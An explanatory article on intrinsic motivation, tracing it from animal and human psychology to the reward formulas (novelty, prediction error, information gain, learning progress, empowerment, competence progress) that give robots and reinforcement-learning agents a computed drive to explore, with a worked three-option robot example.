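# Intrinsic motivation from psychology to robots and artificial agents, and its place in inferring human values

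## What is intrinsic motivation, and why did engineers borrow it?

Intrinsic motivation is the drive to do something, such as exploring or practising, for its own sake rather than for a separate result. Psychologists apply the term to play, curiosity and the satisfaction of getting better at a skill. They contrast it with extrinsic motivation, in which the activity is a means to something else, such as food, wages or a good grade. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci revisited this contrast in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000), and both psychologists and roboticists quote their wording. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have tried to give robots and learning programs a similar drive by having them calculate their own rewards.

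The term goes back to animal experiments of around 1950. Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical puzzle. The monkeys spent many hours on it and learned to unlatch it without error, though they got no food or water for doing so. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, describes this study and others in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places before eating, or crossed electrified grids to reach them. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) lists monkeys that worked for a chance to watch other monkeys through a window, and mice that worked for only a click or a movement of the cage floor. Human infants also grasp, throw, bite and shout at whatever new object comes within reach.

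All this was hard to explain with the leading theory of the day, Clark Hull's, which held that behaviour serves bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and that whatever reduces a need acts as a reward. Anything that regularly comes before that reward becomes rewarding too. A defender of Hull could therefore reply that the monkeys had come to like handling things because they had once found food that way. Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists rejected that reply. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned the association. And a learned reward loses its effect unless the original reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore keeps working as a reward by itself. Nobody denied that exploring helps animals survive, but they disagreed about whether each animal has to learn that during its own life.

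### What makes an activity interesting?

Psychologists first tried to repair Hull's theory by adding drives to his list. Harlow's group proposed a drive to manipulate, and others a drive to explore. In 1959 Robert White, a psychologist at Harvard, argued that such additions would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition. Hunger reflects a deficit in the body and ends with a meal, whereas exploration reflects no deficit and tapers off gradually. An exploring animal also often seeks more novelty, which on Hull's account should feel like seeking more hunger. White grouped exploration, manipulation and general activity under "effectance", the urge to have effects on one's surroundings. It produces competence, the ability to deal with those surroundings effectively. Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White* contrasts this with the psychoanalytic theory of the time, which focused on sex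 and aggression. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace White's idea back to Robert Woodworth, who in 1918 already counted exploration as part of our inborn makeup.

White's account explains why an infant bangs a spoon, but it doesn't explain how to measure the effect of a bang, or why the infant drops the spoon after ten minutes and reaches for a saucepan lid.

Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at Toronto, treated novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity as central to exploration in *Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish version of a 1966 *Science* article. He called these properties "collative" because each depends on comparing the present with the past, an event with what the observer expected, or one part of a picture with the rest. In one experiment, he showed people pairs of animal drawings over ten trials. The drawing on one side stayed the same while the other changed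 each time, and people spent less and less time looking at the repeated one.

People looked longer at the more complex of two fairly plain figures, but when Berlyne added far more intricate ones, looking time rose with complexity to a peak and then fell. Infants behaved similarly. In one study, newborns preferred a 2-by-2 checkerboard to finer ones. In another, eight-week-olds preferred a moderately fine board and twenty-week-olds preferred a 24-by-24 board. Better eyesight does not explain the shift, since the younger infants could already tell the 24-by-24 board from plain grey.

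Interest seems to favour an intermediate level of complexity, and that level moves as the observer learns. William Dember and Robert Earl built a theory on this idea in 1957, after watching rats in a figure-eight runway that had a plainer pattern on the walls of one loop and a busier one in the other. Rats that first preferred the plainer loop often moved to the busier one, but rats that started in the busier loop rarely moved back. Neither Dember and Earl nor Berlyne supplied a way to predict the preferred level, which Berlyne found varied a great deal between individuals and groups. He also separated two kinds of exploration that might be hard to cover with a single formula. An animal that lacks a particular piece of information feels uncomfortable and looks for that piece. Berlyne called this specific exploration, and it was the only kind he counted as curiosity. A bored animal seeks stimulation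 from any source, which he called diversive exploration.

Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow extends the idea of a middle level from what people look at to what they do. People become absorbed in an activity when its challenge matches their skill, so a climber finds an easy wall dull and an impossible one frustrating. The theory is hard for engineers to use because it has no common scale for challenge and skill. A climber can judge by feel whether a route is about right, but a program needs a quantity that it can calculate before it has tried anything.

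The economist and psychologist George Loewenstein (1994) gave a different answer in *The psychology of curiosity*. He described curiosity as the feeling of deprivation people get when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. He wanted to explain facts that earlier accounts had overlooked: curiosity is intense and short-lived, it goes with impulsiveness, and satisfying it often disappoints. The theory also predicts that curiosity is strongest at a middle level of knowledge, because someone who knows nothing about a subject doesn't notice a gap and someone who knows nearly everything has closed it.

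Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, tested this prediction by asking nineteen students to read 40 trivia questions, guess each answer, and rate both their curiosity and their confidence in the guess. Curiosity was highest when confidence was near 50%. In a later experiment, students had to use up a scarce token or wait to see an answer, and they were more willing to do so when they were more curious. This supports the ratings, which students could give without sacrificing anything.

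*Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) argues that gap theories do not account for exploration that increases uncertainty and do not specify how the brain values gaps of different sizes. The trivia results partly address the second criticism, at least for trivia. They do not address the first, because a quiz question gives the reader a specific gap to fill, whereas someone who wanders into an unfamiliar part of town has no question yet.

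Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory is broader than any of these. They argue that people have three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy (acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (connection with other people) (Deci and Ryan, 2000). The theory developed around questions about human welfare, such as what makes schooling or work go well, and one of its best-known concerns is that payment can weaken interest. Competence resembles something a robot could track, its success rate. Autonomy and relatedness have no such obvious measure, and the theory was never meant to supply one.

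Psychologists have not settled on one account of curiosity. Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, describe four that now coexist, and place Berlyne and Loewenstein together in the one that treats curiosity as a way of managing uncertainty. Berlyne was the natural starting point for engineers because he had pointed out that information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and messages, could help measure his collative variables.

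### Learning from reward

The engineers' main tool was reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step, the agent registers its state, meaning its current situation as far as it can sense it, and takes an action. The action influences the next state, and the agent receives a number with that state, the reward, which is set by a rule called the reward function. The agent picks an action in each state using another rule, its policy, and learns by adjusting the policy to get more reward in the long run.

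Reward often comes late. A backgammon program may receive nothing until the game ends, although an early move decided it. Many agents therefore learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a state:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s\,\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward that follows the next action, $r_2$ is the one after that, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what may happen from state $s$ onwards under the agent's current policy. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching its charging dock and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If it drives straight there, the state one move from the dock has a value of 1, the state two moves away 0.9, and the state three moves away 0.81. Once the robot has learned these values, it can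 tell before any reward arrives that a move towards the dock was good. "Value" here means a forecast of reward and is not directly related to human values, the things a person cares about.

Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next given an action. A robot with a world model can compare two routes without driving either. It can also measure how wrong its predictions are by comparing them with what its sensors then detect.

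The mathematics takes the reward function as given and doesn't specify where it comes from. Barto counts this as an advantage, because the same learning procedure works whether the reward tracks fuel, points in a game or surprise. "Reward" here means a quantity that the agent learns to increase, and doesn't imply that the agent enjoys it.

### Why "intrinsic" cannot simply mean "internal"

Barto argues that reinforcement learning can deal with intrinsic motivation as well as extrinsic. Many people thought it was limited to extrinsic motivation because textbook diagrams show an agent receiving reward from its environment, which suggests a trainer handing out biscuits. In Barto's reading, the "agent" is only the component of an animal or robot that learns from reward, and its environment is everything else, including the rest of the animal's own body and brain. The "critic", the mechanism that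 scores each state, is part of the nervous system. When someone pats a dog on the head, for example, the reward signal arises inside the dog.

If that is right, every reward signal is internal, so being internal doesn't distinguish intrinsic rewards from extrinsic ones. What triggers the signal doesn't distinguish them either. Water is an extrinsic reward, but how rewarding it is depends on the animal's internal state, since it does little for an animal that isn't thirsty. Curiosity, which is intrinsic, usually requires an external object.

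Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, make the same point using homework as an example. One child does his homework to avoid punishment by his parents, and another does hers because she believes it will lead to her dream job. The second child's motivation is internal, because the reason is her own, but it is also extrinsic, because the homework is a means to something else. Only a child who enjoys the problems themselves is intrinsically motivated. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, likewise treat extrinsic motives that a person has made her own as a form of autonomous motivation.

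We can't use enjoyment to test whether a machine is intrinsically motivated. Oudeyer and Kaplan therefore draw on Berlyne to propose that a motivation is intrinsic when it depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what they mean. Under this definition, a robot that seeks surprising sensor readings is intrinsically motivated, no matter which sensor produces them. Seeking a high battery reading doesn't count, even though the battery is inside the robot, because that reward depends on the reading being about energy.

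Barto doubts that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can be sharply separated. He sees a continuum from rewards with an obvious biological use, such as eating, to rewards like play, whose use is remote and uncertain. He may be right about animals. In a machine, though, someone can read the code and see what the reward depends on, so the informational test is useful there. Under that test, an intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own knowledge, predictions or abilities, while an extrinsic reward is tied to a particular outcome in the world, such as food, money or points in a game. This definition of intrinsic reward excludes relatedness, one of Deci and Ryan's three needs, because it matters a good deal to a child who the other person is.

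### What the engineers were after

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes a reward function for each task. A household robot that must open drawers, stack cups and turn keys needs a separate function for each, and it learns each task more or less from scratch. If the reward comes only after a long sequence of correct actions, an untrained robot may never reach it.

White's notion of competence suggested a way round this. An animal that has played with many objects has skills it can combine when a real problem turns up. Barto hoped robots would do the same, spending their idle time building general skills under an intrinsic reward and drawing on them later for tasks that nobody had foreseen. He adds that the fair test of such a robot is its performance over a collection of tasks. Baldassarre and colleagues go further, hoping for systems that keep extending their own knowledge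 and skills indefinitely.

The first attempts owed little to White. In 1976 Douglas Lenat's program AM searched for mathematical concepts using hand-written rules about what counts as interesting. Jürgen Schmidhuber made the key simplification in 1991, when he saw that curiosity needs no separate machinery. A designer can reward the agent for improving its world model, and the procedure that already learns to reach goals will learn to seek those improvements. Richard Sutton proposed an "exploration bonus" in the same year.

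The explicit link to the psychologists came later. Baldassarre and colleagues, including Barto, date it to papers that Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez published in 2004 and 2005. Those papers combined intrinsic reward with methods for learning reusable skills, so that an agent could treat a whole routine as a single action. Around the same time, researchers in the emerging field of developmental robotics wanted robots to acquire abilities in stages, as infants do. By 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner had a system of this kind running on a physical robot.

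The two lines of work differed over what an intrinsic reward is for. Schmidhuber put prediction first, with the agent exploring to improve its world model and control following from that. Barto put control first, and argued that people forecast the weather because a forecast tells them whether to take an umbrella. Oudeyer and Kaplan drew much the same distinction between knowledge-based rewards, which depend on how the agent's predictions compare with what it observes, and competence-based rewards, which depend on how well it reaches goals it sets for itself. Baldassarre and colleagues report that the knowledge-based family has since divided into rewards for novelty and rewards for surprise. A robot can encounter a new object without having predicted anything about it, and it can also be surprised by what a familiar object does.

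## How is curiosity turned into a reward that a machine can compute?

A programmer who wants a curious robot has to pick a number for it to calculate after each action. The psychologists' theories were of limited help: Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, judged that nobody could program them as they stood and that they were sometimes inconsistent. Researchers have since proposed many formulas, most of which make one psychological idea exact. The intrinsic reward usually joins the extrinsic one in a weighted sum:

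$$r = r^{e} + \beta\, r^{i}$$

Here $r^{e}$ is the extrinsic reward, $r^{i}$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ is a weight that the designer chooses. The measures differ in how they define $r^{i}$.

To compare them, imagine a robot that can do three things, none of which earns an extrinsic reward. It can pull a lever that it has visited 100 times and mastered. Its prediction error there has fallen to 0.02 (0 would be perfect), and the lever's four settings have four distinct outcomes. It can watch a screen of random static, where its error stays at 0.50, no frame ever repeats and its actions change nothing. Or it can handle a new toy that it has visited 25 times. Its error there has fallen from 0.40 to 0.30, and it can produce two outcomes that it can tell apart.

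### Novelty and prediction error

Novelty is how rarely the robot has met a situation before. The usual bonus is

$$r^{i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of times the robot has visited state $s$, including the present visit. The lever earns 0.10 and the toy 0.20. Each frame of static is new, so it earns 1, and the robot watches the static. The bonus shrinks with repetition, much as Berlyne's subjects spent less time looking at a drawing they kept seeing.

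The square root comes from statistics, where four times as many observations halve the uncertainty of an average. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, note that most theoretical results on exploration depend on this rate. In a world small enough for a table of counts, the bonus guarantees a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best behaviour.

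Most worlds are too big for such a table. A camera image almost never recurs pixel for pixel, so almost everything looks equally new. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walker whose states and actions take 26 numbers to describe. If a programmer sorted each number into only ten bins, the table would need $10^{26}$ entries.

Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". Their agent keeps a density model, which estimates how probable each state is, given the states it has seen so far. Let $\rho$ be that probability just before the agent sees a state and $\rho'$ the probability just after. One more sighting barely changes the estimate for a familiar state but changes it a lot, in proportion, for a new one. The pseudo-count is

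$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose the robot has spent 100 steps with the lever and 25 with the toy. Simple frequencies give $\rho = 25/125$ and $\rho' = 26/126$ for the toy, and the formula returns exactly 25. A density model that also detects similarities between states can give sensible counts for states that never recur exactly. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player walks a chicken across a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones, even though the cars were in different places each time. A good enough density model might also treat all static as alike, so that it would stop being novel.

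Even a perfect count does not reflect what the robot already knows. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020) argues that novelty tends to be an inefficient way to improve a world model because it does not adapt to that model. For example, a robot seeking novelty would inspect a hundred hotel rooms that differ only in the number on the door.

Prediction error, also called surprise, does depend on the world model. It renders what Berlyne called surprisingness, a mismatch between what the observer expected and what happened:

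$$r^{i} = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

Here $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the state the robot predicted, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that followed, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The robot earns 0.02 for the lever, 0.30 for the toy and 0.50 for the static. It watches the static again, and this time it never has a reason to leave, because random frames stay unpredictable however long it watches. This is called the noisy-TV problem. Schmidhuber (2008) recalls in *Driven by Compression Progress* that his first curious agents, in 1990, used this reward on the optimistic assumption that a predictor will improve wherever its errors are large.

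The theories of Dember, Earl and Berlyne suggest a different reward, one that peaks at a moderate error. Oudeyer and Kaplan write it as

$$r^{i} = C_1\, e^{-C_2 (E - E^{*})^2}$$

where $E$ is the prediction error, $E^{*}$ is the preferred error, and the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ set the height and narrowness of the peak. If the designer sets $E^{*}$ to 0.30, the robot plays with the toy. At 0.50 it watches the static. The formula leaves the designer to guess the preferred level and to hope that one level suits every activity.

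### Information gain

The trouble with prediction error is that it adds together two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the robot's ignorance, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world itself, and no amount of data removes it. Information gain is meant to reward only progress on the first. It measures how much an observation changes the robot's beliefs, meaning the probabilities it assigns to rival versions of its world model:

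$$r^{i} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\theta \mid h, a, s')\,\big\|\,p(\theta \mid h)\,\big] = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid h,a,s') \log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid h,a,s')}{p(\theta \mid h)}$$

Each $\theta$ is one version of the world model, $h$ is everything the robot has experienced so far, $a$ is its action, and $s'$ is what it then observes. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the observation changes none of the probabilities.

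Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the toy, that it squeaks when squeezed and that it squeaks when shaken, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It squeezes the toy and hears a faint squeak, which moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The information gain, measured as the divergence between the old and new probabilities, is 0.53 bits. If a later test moves them back to 0.5 each, the robot gains another 0.74 bits, although it is now less certain than before. Oudeyer and Kaplan instead define information gain as a drop in uncertainty, which would make the second test a loss. Houthooft and colleagues show that, for uncertainty about the world model, the two definitions agree when averaged over possible outcomes, but for a single observation they can have opposite signs. The divergence can reward a discovery that leaves the robot less certain, which is hard to explain with theories that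 treat curiosity as closing a gap in knowledge.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove a simple relation between surprise and information gain. They measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observation. On average,

$$\text{surprise} = \text{information gain} + \text{noise}$$

where the last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew exactly how the world worked. A toss of a coin known to be fair carries one bit of surprise, all of it noise. A test that will settle which of two equally likely hypotheses is true also carries one bit of surprise, all of it information gain.

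So information gain leads the robot to the toy only if its world model can represent noise as random. A model that includes the hypothesis "each pixel is random" soon assigns it a high probability, and further frames don't change that. If every hypothesis in the model predicts one definite picture, each frame can shift the probabilities again, and the robot may keep earning a reward for watching static without learning anything.

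The result also depends on what the beliefs are about. Belikov's *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that rewards information about the current state of the world rather than its rules. Under that version, a robot gains about 2.6 bits from every throw of a fair die because it learns which face came up, so it could throw dice forever. This is easy to miss because papers use different terms. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) uses "surprise" for the change in beliefs, which most robotics papers would call information gain.

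The main practical weakness is that updating its beliefs exactly requires the robot to weigh every possible version of its world model, which is generally impossible for a neural network. Houthooft and colleagues use a network that stores a mean and a spread for each connection instead of a single number, and their reward is how far those means and spreads move when the network learns.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) instead has the agent estimate how much noise to expect and subtract that from its prediction error, so the two should cancel when it watches static. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, object that such methods need a lot of data before they can reliably filter out noise, and by then the robot has already wasted much of its time watching it.

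Elmoznino and colleagues looked for an easier way to compute information gain using sequence models, which can adapt their predictions to what they have just read without retraining. They proved that no reward built from a finite number of these predictions equals information gain in every environment. But they found a good approximation for environments where the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as when a scientist chooses among separate experiments.

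### Learning progress and compression progress

A cheaper idea is to ignore the beliefs and watch the errors fall. Learning progress is

$$r^{i} = E_{\text{before}}(x) - E_{\text{after}}(x)$$

where $E_{\text{before}}(x)$ is the robot's error in situation $x$ before it updates its world model and $E_{\text{after}}(x)$ is its error in the same situation afterwards. The toy earns 0.10. The lever and the static earn about 0, the one because the robot has nothing left to learn and the other because it cannot learn anything. The formula steers the robot towards a middle level of difficulty without a preferred error, because an activity stops earning reward once the robot masters it.

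The two errors have to come from comparable situations. Oudeyer and Kaplan warn against simply comparing the robot's recent errors with its earlier ones, because a robot that stopped trying to predict a leaf in the wind and turned to a white wall would seem to have learned a great deal. Our robot would likewise earn 0.48 by turning from the static to the lever.

Schmidhuber's solution in 1991 was to test the predictor on a situation just before and just after it learned from that situation. This works unless the predictor memorises the situation, which lowers its error there without improving its predictions on the next one. Another solution, which Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner tested on a robot, groups similar situations into regions and compares average errors within each region over time.

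Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate the previous model's average error, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error. They prove that, if the noise is Gaussian, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero when the gain is zero. Without the averaging, the reward can be negative even when the robot has learned something.

One weakness of learning progress is that the robot has to practise an activity for a while before it can measure any progress. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) report in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* that one of their earlier methods worked only with up to about nine or ten dimensions of movement. With more dimensions, the robot could not collect enough samples in each region to compare them.

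Schmidhuber's formal theory extends learning progress from single predictions to everything the agent has ever experienced. A good predictor can also compress data, because the agent need only store the cases where the prediction was wrong. He therefore has the agent store its whole history and keep looking for a shorter description of it. The reward is the number of bits it saves:

$$r^{i}(t+1) = C\big(p_t, h_{\le t+1}\big) - C\big(p_{t+1}, h_{\le t+1}\big)$$

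Here $h_{\le t+1}$ is the history up to and including the newest observation, $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ are the old and improved compressors, and $C$ is the number of bits each needs to encode that history. Both compressors must encode the same history, because otherwise a longer history would look like a loss and a change of scene might look like a gain. If our robot's experience took 10,000 bits to encode before it understood the toy and 9,400 afterwards, its reward would be 600.

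Schmidhuber argues that an agent would find both a dark room and white noise boring, because the room is already fully compressible and the noise never will be. By the usual definition from information theory, the noise would be highly surprising, so he rejects that definition. He calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. Newton's law of gravity was a discovery in this sense because one short rule replaced a long list of observations of falling objects. He credits the psychologist Jean Piaget with an informal version of the theory, in which children fit new experiences into existing schemas and revise the schemas when the experiences don't fit.

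He applies the theory to art, music, science and jokes, but supports this mostly with anecdotes, such as his memory of grinning at himself in the mirror as he learned to juggle three balls. He suggests controlled experiments that others could run. The theory also has technical limits. No general method finds the shortest program that produces a given set of data, so the reward depends on which regularities a particular compressor can find. A short program can produce all the digits of $\pi$, but a statistical learner that sees only a limited stretch of them will predict the next one no better than chance, so it would treat them as noise. Testing every new compressor on a lifetime of data takes a lot of computation.

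These measures are closely related. Houthooft and colleagues show that, if the model fits its history as well as possible, compression progress is information gain with the two sets of beliefs swapped, and the swap made no noticeable difference in their experiments. Bellemare and colleagues link information gain to counting by showing that, for their density models, the gain is never more than $1/\hat{N}$. After 25 visits to the toy, the gain is at most 0.04 while the novelty bonus is 0.20, so the bonus pushes the robot to explore more. They also say that a reward that shrinks as fast as $1/\hat{N}$ is too weak to guarantee near-optimal exploration. However, the gain in their theorem concerns how often states turn up, not how they respond to the robot's actions.

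### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment, which depends only on whether the robot can affect what it sees. None of the measures described so far depends on this. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew gives them another option. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) connects empowerment with learned helplessness, psychologist Martin Seligman's name for what happens to people whose actions seem to make no difference. Empowerment is also close to White's effectance.

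Formally, empowerment is a channel capacity, the most information that a sender can reliably get through a channel such as a telephone line. The robot's actions are the input and its later sensations are the output:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[\, H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \,\big]$$

$A$ is the robot's action, $S'$ is what it senses next, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The maximum is over all possible distributions $p(a)$, which give the probability that the robot chooses each action. $H(S' \mid s)$ is large when the robot could sense many different things next, and $H(S' \mid A,s)$ is small when its action determines which one it will sense.

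Without noise, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the robot can produce. The lever has four, which gives 2 bits, and the toy has two, which gives 1 bit. The static varies a lot, but the robot's choices don't affect it, so the two entropies are equal and the empowerment is 0. The robot therefore pulls the lever, which it would leave alone under every measure of learning.

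Empowerment measured over one step can miss control that takes several steps to exert. Belikov describes a device with two possible actions that responds only after the agent has acted twice, and shows whether the two actions differed. A single action has no visible effect, so one-step empowerment is 0, while two-step empowerment is 1 bit. In the original version for several steps, the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and only the final state counts. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on what has happened so far and counts everything along the way. The maximum is then $T \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$ bits for $T$ steps and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, or 6 bits for three pulls of a four-way lever.

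Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as complementing curiosity because it is not designed for exploration. It ranks states by what the agent could do there, without requiring the agent to do any of it, and it works best once the agent knows how its surroundings respond. If our toy really had eight functions, it would offer 3 bits of empowerment, more than the lever. But the robot has found only two, and empowerment gives it no reason to look for the rest.

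Belikov points out that an agent can also become stuck on any switch with many settings. According to *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), the standard algorithm is too slow for a robot to use while it is operating. With continuous movements and no noise, the measure can become infinite, so a designer has to add noise to the robot's actions or sensations. The designer also has to limit the range of movement, or the robot could raise its score by making larger movements.

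### Competence at self-chosen goals

Competence measures give the robot something to aim at. It sets itself a goal $g$, tries to reach it, and measures the distance $d(g,t)$ between the goal and the result of its attempt at time $t$. The robot could earn the distance itself, which would reward it for choosing goals at which it does worst, and impossible goals would then be the best of all. Oudeyer and Kaplan prefer competence progress, their rendering of flow:

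$$r^{i} = d(g, t-\Delta) - d(g, t)$$

where $t-\Delta$ is the time of an earlier attempt at the same goal. For goals that the robot either meets or misses, it can use its success rate instead. Suppose it is trying to make the toy squeak, and it now succeeds six times in ten, up from four. That is progress of 0.2. It can already set the lever at will and will never make the screen show a particular frame, so it earns nothing from either. The climber's problem of comparing challenge with skill disappears, because the formula refers only to the robot's results.

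Baranes and Oudeyer explain why it isn't enough for a robot to reward itself for better predictions. Such a robot may learn ten ways to push a ball forward, because each improves its predictions about its arm. A robot that sets goals for the ball is more likely to learn to push it in ten directions, which is more useful. It can also search a smaller space, because a ball has far fewer positions than an arm with many joints has movements.

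Self-determination theory treats competence as one need, but Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, work from an analysis that found four ideas in its texts: having an effect, using a skill, performing well and growing in ability. They match them to different algorithms. For having an effect they choose one called RIDE, whose reward is

$$r^{i} = \frac{\lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert}{\sqrt{N(s')}}$$

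where $\phi$ describes a state by the features that the agent can control. The top measures how much the agent changed and the bottom is the familiar count. White's original account of effectance required novelty, and later texts in self-determination theory dropped it. The formula makes that difference visible, since removing the bottom half gives the later version. For using a skill they choose DIAYN, which rewards an agent when an observer network can tell from the resulting state which of its skills it is using. Belikov notes that such an agent can earn plenty by making small, easily distinguished movements close to where it started.

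Competence measures require a set of goals, a way to tell how close each attempt came, and enough attempts at each goal to detect a trend. *MAGELLAN* (2025) compares ways of estimating competence for language-model agents with 25,000 to 100,000 possible goals. Some agents earn a reward equal to the size of the error in their own forecast of reward, whether the result was better or worse than expected. *Subjective functions* (2025) points out that these agents will also pursue goals that turn out to be disappointing.

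### Three families, and three different choices

Novelty, prediction error, information gain and learning progress belong to Oudeyer and Kaplan's knowledge-based category, and competence progress to their competence-based one. Knowledge does not guarantee competence, since someone may predict the weather perfectly without being able to change it.

Their third family, morphological measures, compares signals that arrive at the same moment and needs no memory at all. Their example is synchronicity, which rewards a robot when many of its channels vary together. For two channels $X$ and $Y$ the reward is

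$$r^{i} = C\,\frac{H(X,Y)}{H(X \mid Y) + H(Y \mid X)}$$

where $C$ is a constant, the top is the total uncertainty in the pair, and the bottom is the uncertainty left in each once the other is known. The robot might earn it by watching its own hand, because the joint sensors and the camera change together. The reward has no limit as the two channels become copies of each other, so a duplicated sensor would fascinate such a robot. It also never wears off, whereas measures based on learned knowledge or competence change as the robot learns.

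Empowerment fits this scheme awkwardly. It is about control, but Oudeyer and Kaplan class it as knowledge-based because it involves no goals. Lintunen and colleagues place some of the measures derived from it under competence. The scheme also includes a reward for familiarity, calculated as a constant divided by the prediction error. This reward is intrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, even though it discourages exploration.

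| Reward | Lever | Static | Toy | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Static |
| Prediction error | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Static |
| Information gain | near 0 | near 0 if the model represents noise; otherwise possibly high | above 0 | Toy, if the model represents noise |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | Toy |
| Compression progress | near 0 | near 0 | above 0 | Toy |
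| Competence progress | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Toy |
| Empowerment (bits) | 2 | 0 | 1 | Lever |
| Familiarity ($C = 1$) | 50 | 2 | 3.3 | Lever |

"Curiosity" therefore names several different objectives, and a robot with the same body and history would behave differently under each. More computing power would not remove these differences, because the objectives would reward different things even if the robot calculated each one perfectly.

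The measures also diverge outside invented examples. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, calculated three of them from the same records of adults, children and learning programs playing Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. The variety of states players had visited rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. People's information gain per episode fell as they ran out of easy discoveries. The researchers approximated information gain using the logarithm of visit counts, a measure close to what other papers call novelty.

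## What did robots learn when they were rewarded for learning?

Rewarding learning progress led the imaginary robot away from the static and towards the toy. Real robots have noisy sensors and almost never meet the same situation twice, so it wasn't obvious that the formula would work on one. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, built a version that did and named it Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC). They wanted a robot to decide for itself what to practise, as infants do. Infants often prefer a bunch of keys to the toy an adult has picked out. Roboticists with a hard task to teach often prepared easier versions by hand, and had to start again for every new task. It was also difficult to guess which versions would be easier for a machine.

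### How Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity works

The robot stores every experience as a record of what its sensors read, what it did, and what the sensors read next. At first all the records belong to a single region. Once a region holds about 250 records, the program splits it in two. It can split along any sensor reading or motor setting, and it chooses the split that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible, measured by the variance of the next sensor readings in the two halves, weighted by the number of records in each. Each half can split again later, so the robot gradually sorts its experience into kinds of situation that nobody defined for it.

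Every region has its own predictor, which learns only from that region's records. Oudeyer and colleagues used a very simple one that looks up the most similar past situations and predicts the same outcome. Each time the robot acts, the program adds the squared prediction error to the list for the relevant region. Learning progress is the fall in the average error:

$$L_R = \langle e_R \rangle_{k-\tau} - \langle e_R \rangle_{k}$$

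Here $e_R$ stands for the errors in region $R$, $k$ counts the predictions made in that region, and the angle brackets mean an average over roughly the last 25 errors. The gap $\tau$ is typically 15, so the program compares the current average with the average from 15 predictions earlier. If the errors in a region fall steadily by 0.002 per prediction, the region's progress is 0.03. Without averaging, one lucky prediction could be mistaken for learning.

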